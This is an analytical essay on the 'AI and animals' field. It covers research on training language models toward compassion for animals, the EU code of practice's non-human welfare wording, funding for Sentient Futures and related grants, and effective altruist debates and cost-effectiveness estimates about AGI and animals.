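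This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the first copy learned from about 27 times as much relevant text. A better comparison used documents on an unrelated subject, urban density, produced in the same way. The animal documents led to a score of 55.7%, against 44.8% for the urban density ones. The model also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the animal documents never mentioned. Documents that tied compassion to AI assistants worked better than ones that praised animal welfare without mentioning AI, as the hypothesis predicts.

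Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, which could have biased the scores. When Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried other models as writers, Gemini's documents led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5's and 37.3% for Grok 4 Fast's. They suggest that Gemini's documents were of higher quality, but a judge that gives higher scores to its own style would produce the same pattern, and the judges in the first AnimalHarmBench had shown that kind of bias. The urban density comparison is less exposed to this problem because the same process produced both sets of documents.

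The effect also wears off with ordinary assistant training. After 2,500 examples, the copy trained on documents had fallen from 77% to 47.9%, while the other copy scored 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, the two were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%. AI companies train their assistants on far more examples than that.

In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether the kind of later training affects how well a model retains compassion. They started with a compassion-trained Llama that scored 60.2% on ANIMA's English questions. Training it on 5,000 examples of helpful answers cut the score to 35.7%. After the same amount of training on computer code instead, the score was 65.2%, a rise too small to be significant. They conclude that training on code preserves compassion much better than training on helpful answers.

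The results for reinforcement learning are less encouraging. Combining the starting model's English and non-English scores gives about 44%. Across all languages, the model scored 15.4% after being rewarded for helpfulness and 30.3% after being rewarded for good code, so even the coding version seems to have lost around a third of its score. A company that sells an assistant can't skip helpfulness training, so it would need to train for compassion again afterwards or throughout.

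More text of the right kind may not be enough either. *Helpfulness Hurts* and the first paper both used thousands of documents, but in *Assert, Don't Describe*, training on 100 short passages in favour of animal welfare lowered Llama's score, probably because the narrow set of texts replaced some of what the model had learned from a broader one. This is an argument for a large and varied collection, which the website tries to produce by inviting prompts from the public. The published experiments used other documents, though, so they don't show how well the website's stories work. Companies might also object to reports of invented research, a problem that openly fictional stories avoid.

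### The EU code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has no substantive provisions about animals. Companies that make the most advanced models can show that they comply with the Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories promise to look for "systemic risks" from their models. The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes risks to "the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, and democratic processes" among the examples they can draw on.

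A company that signs must therefore consider nonhuman welfare when it lists the risks its model might pose. It then decides which of these risks are systemic, meaning that they are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. If harm to animals qualifies, the company has to test for it, decide how much is acceptable and reduce anything above that level before release. If not, the company has no further duty. A company would have a good argument that such harm doesn't qualify, because helping someone run a chicken farm, for example, probably doesn't require a frontier model.

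Only four risks always count as systemic under the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. CaML therefore overstates the code's position when it says in the Faunalytics article that the code lists nonhuman welfare as a systemic risk. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* shows that nonhuman welfare was already on the optional list in an earlier draft.

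Li credits the wording to a small team of "mostly volunteers" and people who took time out of their normal jobs. Frontier Animals credits Anima International, an animal protection charity. Both accounts can be true, because Anima International's team, Kanepajs and Moret were among the people who coordinated the effort over eight months. Under *Other Projects* on a personal website, Moret claims only to have contributed, and it isn't clear who did the most.

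The group based its argument on Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to animal welfare in several areas, including technological development. Li says there was almost no opposition, because the animal industries don't keep track of frontier AI regulation. They may also have had little reason to object to such weak wording. Li describes it as a precedent to build on, but admits that her field lacks the capacity to make sure it is enforced.

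### A game about advanced AI

In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal movement met in Warsaw to act out the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They played governments, AI companies, meat producers, alternative protein companies, advocates, funders and the media, and negotiated in character in four rounds over three hours. Sentient Futures had adapted the rules from an exercise based on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress.

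The game's scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat by executive order. After the second round, American companies announced AGI. Campaigns against the Chinese farms had little effect on consumers, who cared more about price. By the end, the great powers were close to war.

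The organisers concluded that food security takes priority over animal welfare whenever people fear war or shortages, and that public pressure campaigns are too slow for a period of rapid change. They recommended arguing for alternative proteins as a secure source of food, and building relationships with AI companies. The early American ban was also hard to undo, and Li now cites the game as a reason to oppose such bans.

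In one scenario, vegan staff at an AI company go on strike over the use of its technology in animal farming, and briefly win. Once AGI arrives, the company no longer needs them, and the government orders their dismissal. If this is realistic, Li's internal champions have influence only for the next few years, which should worry anyone who relies on sympathetic employees.

The organisers say the game was not a prediction. An earlier run also ended with the United States and China heading for war, but the game was based on a scenario about an AI race between those two countries, so this is weak evidence that the same will happen in reality. The game is more useful for finding plans that depend on having a lot of time.

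### How much of this work is about digital minds?

Almost all of this work concerns animals. The first AnimalHarmBench and the game were entirely about them, and ANIMA is too, apart from a criterion about unfamiliar beings that might be sentient. The European code's phrase "non-human welfare" could cover AI systems, but the campaigners based their case on a treaty article about animals. Only the story project gives digital minds and animals equal prominence. CaML's *Our Research* describes it as a training collection for animals and digital minds.

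The main exception is MORU (Moral Reasoning Under Uncertainty), ANIMA's companion benchmark, whose questions cover humans, aliens and digital minds. In the first results, from around the start of 2026, scores ranged from 67.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.4% for GPT-5.2, according to the test's announcement, *MORU*. All the models were weak on taking precautions with unfamiliar beings that might be sentient, the criterion that matters most for digital minds.

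CaML says that models rank in much the same order on MORU as on ANIMA, and infers that compassion is a general trait that varies between models. If so, one project might help both animals and digital minds. But the two tests share several criteria, such as harm minimisation and openness about trade-offs, so a model that writes long, careful answers would tend to do well on both whatever its values. A high score would also mean only that a model reasons well about digital minds, which wouldn't directly protect the model itself from the harm that Moret thinks training might cause.

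## Where does it stand in effective altruism, and does its approach help animals?

Sentient Futures is closely tied to effective altruism. It times most of its events around EA Global and has borrowed office space from Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities. Some attendees work for organisations that effective altruists fund. The movement's main website lists the Sentient Futures Project Incubator among its opportunities, and Li answers critics and donors on the EA Forum.

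These ties did not make fundraising easy at first. In 2024 Li wrote on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, that she had approached four grantmakers in effective altruism, AI safety and animal welfare without much success. She did not apply to the EA Animal Welfare Fund because the application would take too much time for a small chance of a grant. Donors on Manifund later reimbursed most of the cost of the first London conference.

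### Its own money and the field's

Sentient Futures does not seem to publish an annual budget or a full list of funders, but its three conferences in 2025 cost about $130,000 in total. If tickets covered a third of that, donors had to cover almost $90,000, plus any salaries. At least $13,500 came through Manifund. The organization also raised $40,000 in a year-end appeal, twice its goal, after a funder called Mobius offered to match $10,000 (Sentient Futures, 2025).

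Li rented an office at Mox, a co-working space in the Bay Area, for $3,200 a month. Donors gave $4,100 towards the rent, enough for about five weeks. In 2026 Sentient Futures asked for as little as $10,000 to cover computing costs for one round of the Incubator.

Much more money is available to the wider field. In *Request for Proposals for AI x Animals*, Max Taylor and Kevin Xia (2026) announced in January a pool of over $300,000 from the Navigation Fund, Coefficient Giving and the Stray Dog Institute. They expected to support 5 to 20 projects with $10,000 to $50,000 each. Their three priorities are field-building, research, and tools for advocates, and do not include changing the values of AI models.

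The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, planned an animal welfare round of $2 million to $4 million. The fund was particularly interested in AI, but because any animal welfare work was eligible, much of the money may go to projects that don't involve AI.

The Falcon Fund is the most specialised of the three. Abramovitch and Austin (2026) launched it on 24 April in *Manifund's Falcon Fund*. Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has donated about $1.5 million of his own money, makes the decisions alone and aims to answer applicants within a week. According to Manifund's *Falcon Fund*, the target was $2 million by 15 May, but Manifund later reopened the appeal with a lower minimum.

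Li expects people who work at AI companies to give far more than the sums above, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars for animal welfare. But nobody has publicly promised this money, and donors who care about animals might well prefer established charities.

The payments that can be traced so far are small. The pooled call was due to choose its projects by late July, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund by the end of November, but neither seems to have published a list of recipients. The Falcon Fund awarded $20,000 to a Sentient Futures project to write training data about animal welfare. Manifund also lists a $20,000 gift to the Project Incubator about a month later, which may be the same money.

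In Manifund's *Animal Welfare Midtraining Data Creation*, Abramovitch wrote that the project was unlikely to have very large effects on models at this scale, and that later reinforcement learning might remove whatever effect it had. He funded it partly because he knew of no other grantmaker who would.

The people involved also know each other well. Li had given the Falcon Fund $1,000 of her own money. Taylor used to run the newsletter of Li's organisation, and Xia works at Hive, which Li co-founded, although both ran the call in a personal capacity. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they make a grant weaker evidence of quality than one from a funder with no connection to the applicants.

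### Siobhan's challenge

Siobhan raised the question about cultivated meat as part of a broader challenge in *AI and animal welfare*, posted about a day after the Falcon Fund launched. Siobhan argued that AI companies build systems to carry out human preferences, and that people generally want cheap meat. In Siobhan's view, persuading a company to mention animals would therefore treat a symptom, and at best add "a thin layer of consideration" that disappears as soon as it conflicts with profit.

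Siobhan also couldn't find anything concrete for advocates to do about the purchasing systems that food companies are building or the AI tools that John Deere and Bayer are selling to farmers. Siobhan wanted someone to name a company's plan, an action that would change it and the number of animals that would suffer less as a result.

Cultivated meat seemed to offer a clearer way to help animals. AI could search for the mix of nutrients, temperatures and growth factors that makes cells multiply fastest, and help design the scaffolds that give the growing cells the texture of meat. If the product became cheap enough, farms would lose customers even if nobody's values changed.

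Li argued for frontier work in her reply. She also said that cultivated meat is less neglected, since governments and universities already fund research on alternative proteins, and that the public might not adopt it even if the technology works.

The path to cultivated meat is also less clear than Siobhan suggested. Itsi Weinstock, who has worked on machine learning for alternative proteins, says the industry lacks the money, talent and data to simulate cell growth on the scale required. Weinstock expects the breakthroughs to come from better-funded areas of biology, and estimates that solving cultivated meat with AI would cost billions. The projects Weinstock wants for AI and animals would cost perhaps a couple of million.

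Siobhan is right that people's indifference limits what AI companies will do, but it also leaves room for changes that cost a company nothing, such as recommending the less cruel mousetrap. Li's win-win changes are least likely to be available in farming, where the largest harms are, because the cruel option there is usually cheaper.

There is also some evidence for the "thin layer". Jasmine Brazilek of CaML reports that in HarvestBench, a game-based test, many models say they should avoid a pig and then drive over it. The most promising example of an easy change, the line about animals in Claude's constitution, has also become less convincing. Aidan Kankyoku, who works on animal welfare in AI at Anima and helps lead the Sentient Futures residency, at first thought the line might explain Claude's better scores, but after more research now gives more credit to Anthropic's general approach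 of training models to have values.

Li also argues that most animal suffering happens in the wild, where cultivated meat would not help, and that advanced AI might one day find ways to reduce it. She says that current models are "awful at reasoning about wild animal welfare" and default to conservation and leaving nature alone. This is a reason to improve how models handle questions about animals even if farming disappears, though any benefit is a long way off.

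### Community first, projects later

Siobhan asked whether the field had found any win-win changes besides the European code. Li said it had nothing as concrete. She mentioned conversations that had changed people's minds, and an idea for including animals in the safety rules for self-driving vehicles, though she admitted that others in effective altruism consider that idea low-impact.

That led Siobhan to ask why Sentient Futures spends time on courses and conferences, which produce results slowly, if AI is about to lock in how animals are treated.

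Li responded that Sentient Futures serves people who are already convinced, and that they need knowledge and contacts before they can do anything useful. She compared the work to letting grass mature before inviting a crowd to play on it. The autumn 2025 course had places for only about 100 of 300 applicants, and the team worked to accept about 200 of 300 the following spring.

The European code is the best evidence for her view. The consultation was too short to train a team from scratch, so advocates could take part only because some of them already understood AI policy and knew each other. But this is one case in about three years, and the result was an optional item in a voluntary code. If very powerful AI is only a few years away, some people now taking an introductory course won't be ready in time.

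Weinstock credits Li with bringing people into a field that the animal movement had neglected, but thinks that building a community before starting concrete projects has confused people about the point. By Weinstock's count in spring 2026, only one small organisation, CaML, was doing direct work on aligning AI with animal welfare, and it had moved to Mexico to save on rent. The field has a summit series, a course, a residency and a mentoring programme, so it is odd that its main research group can't afford to live near the companies it wants to influence.

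The obvious remedy is to fund more direct work, and the Falcon Fund's wish list is a reasonable place to start. It includes better benchmarks, ready-made wording about animals for AI companies' constitutions, and a watchdog to track how farms use AI. The watchdog would partly meet Siobhan's demand for specifics, because advocates can't name a company's plans if nobody is looking at them. Field-building would still help, because these projects need staff.

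The community work would be easier to judge if Sentient Futures measured its effect on animals. The metrics in its Incubator appeal are completed projects on AI safety and alignment, publications, and moves into AI safety jobs, so a round could do well on all three without helping animals. Much of what the community does is also invisible from outside. In one month of spring 2026, only 4% of the messages on its Slack were in public channels.

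### Michael Dickens's estimate

In March 2026, Michael Dickens, a writer on effective altruism, published a rough calculation comparing two ways of spending a dollar. One is general alignment, which here means getting a superintelligent AI to pursue any chosen goal without killing everyone. The other is making sure the chosen goal is good for animals.

The second kind of work helps only if general alignment succeeds and an aligned AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. Dickens assumed that this work is much cheaper and that early spending attracts more spending later.

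| Input | Dickens's value |
|---|---|
| Chance of solving general alignment | 12% |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals anyway | 70% |
| How many times cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 |
| Field-building multiplier (total spending that results from each dollar) | 1 to 10 |
| Badness of the bad outcome, if the good outcome is worth 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

Dickens estimates that a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem, and this figure is easy to reproduce. With a 12% chance that alignment succeeds and a 30% chance that animals then need help, the work matters about 3.6% of the time. The cost advantage averages about 12 and the multiplier about 4, assuming the skewed distributions that are standard for ranges like these. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 1.7. Counting only the benefits to animals, the advantage is 2.7.

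Dickens's 90% range for the second figure is wide, from 0.34 to 7.9, so general alignment could easily be the better option even for someone who cares only about animals.

In this model, the field-building multiplier determines whether animal-specific work or general alignment is more cost-effective for animals. When Dickens set it to 1, so that early work attracts no further spending, general alignment became 1.5 times as cost-effective as animal-specific work. The model's case for animal-specific work therefore depends on the same claim that Sentient Futures makes for itself, that early work makes a field grow. Dickens chose the multiplier's range by intuition and thought both ends were plausible.

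Dickens was even less sure how bad a bad future would be. The default values make it much less bad than a good future is good. But Dickens accepts that someone could reasonably rate a future in which humans spread wild animal suffering across the universe as 100 times as bad as an ordinary good future is good. With a 30% chance of a bad future, if it were more than about 2.3 times as bad as a good one is good, general alignment would harm animals on average, and work on the animal problem would look far more valuable.

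Siobhan objected that the model compares two categories of work without specifying what either involves. That is a fair criticism of using the model to defend Sentient Futures. The model can suggest that the problem deserves some money, but it has no input for whether a conference or a benchmark makes progress on it. Dickens found the two categories too close to choose between, and would rather campaign to delay superintelligence than work on either.

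### Does ordinary AI safety work already help animals?

Dickens's 70% is a guess about a question that the EA Forum debated the same month. During the forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, from 23 to 29 March 2026, users voted on whether AGI that goes well for humans will probably go well for animals, with "probably" defined as a chance of more than 70%. The organisers published the final vote as a chart. Steven Rouk, commenting in *AGI & Animals* (2026), saw a slight majority against the statement. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", and few people mostly agreed.

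Optimists argue that factory farming exists because it is cheap, and that advanced technology will make it obsolete. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* ("AI-pilled" means convinced that AI will soon transform the world) argues that growing a whole brain is a wasteful way to make meat. The essay also describes the AI safety community as the natural home for people who care about sentient beings and take the far future seriously. Its author still worries that humans will fill other planets with nature reserves where wild animals suffer, but thinks that dangers to humans matter more overall. On this view, a future with flourishing humans and no animals would be at least 90% as good as one with both.

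One reply applied that figure to humans, arguing that a superintelligent AI might judge a future without them to be 90% as good as one that includes them, and that nobody would find this reassuring. Others pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, is confident that animals have no moral standing, and that many safety researchers dismiss the question because they think an AI aligned with humans will care about animals, since some humans do.

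Cheap alternatives to meat might not end farming either. Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, argued in the debate that cultivated meat must get past regulators, politicians and consumers, and is less likely to get past all three than any one of them. Simon Eckerström Liedholm of Wild Animal Initiative put the probability of a good outcome for animals at about 30%, mainly because AI would probably lock in current human values. *I used to think aligned ASI would be good* argues that an AI that serves its users probably wouldn't ban factory farming against their wishes, while one that would overrule them on ethical grounds could be catastrophic if its ethics were slightly wrong.

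Kankyoku agreed with the 70% estimate but thought a 30% chance of disaster was far too high to ignore. That seems right, and it justifies some work specifically on animals, though not necessarily lobbying AI companies. Beth Barnes of METR, which evaluates AI models, warned Kankyoku that if companies start taking requests about values, every interest group will make them, and animal advocates would be among the weakest. Li counts the lack of organised opposition as an advantage, but a visible success might provoke opposition.

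Kankyoku suggested a trade. Animal campaigners, who know how to pressure large companies, could help win stronger safety commitments from AI developers. In return, safety researchers would give animals more weight in their technical work. The plan makes good use of each side's skills, but it would be awkward for Sentient Futures, which relies on friendly relations with people at the companies the campaigners would target.
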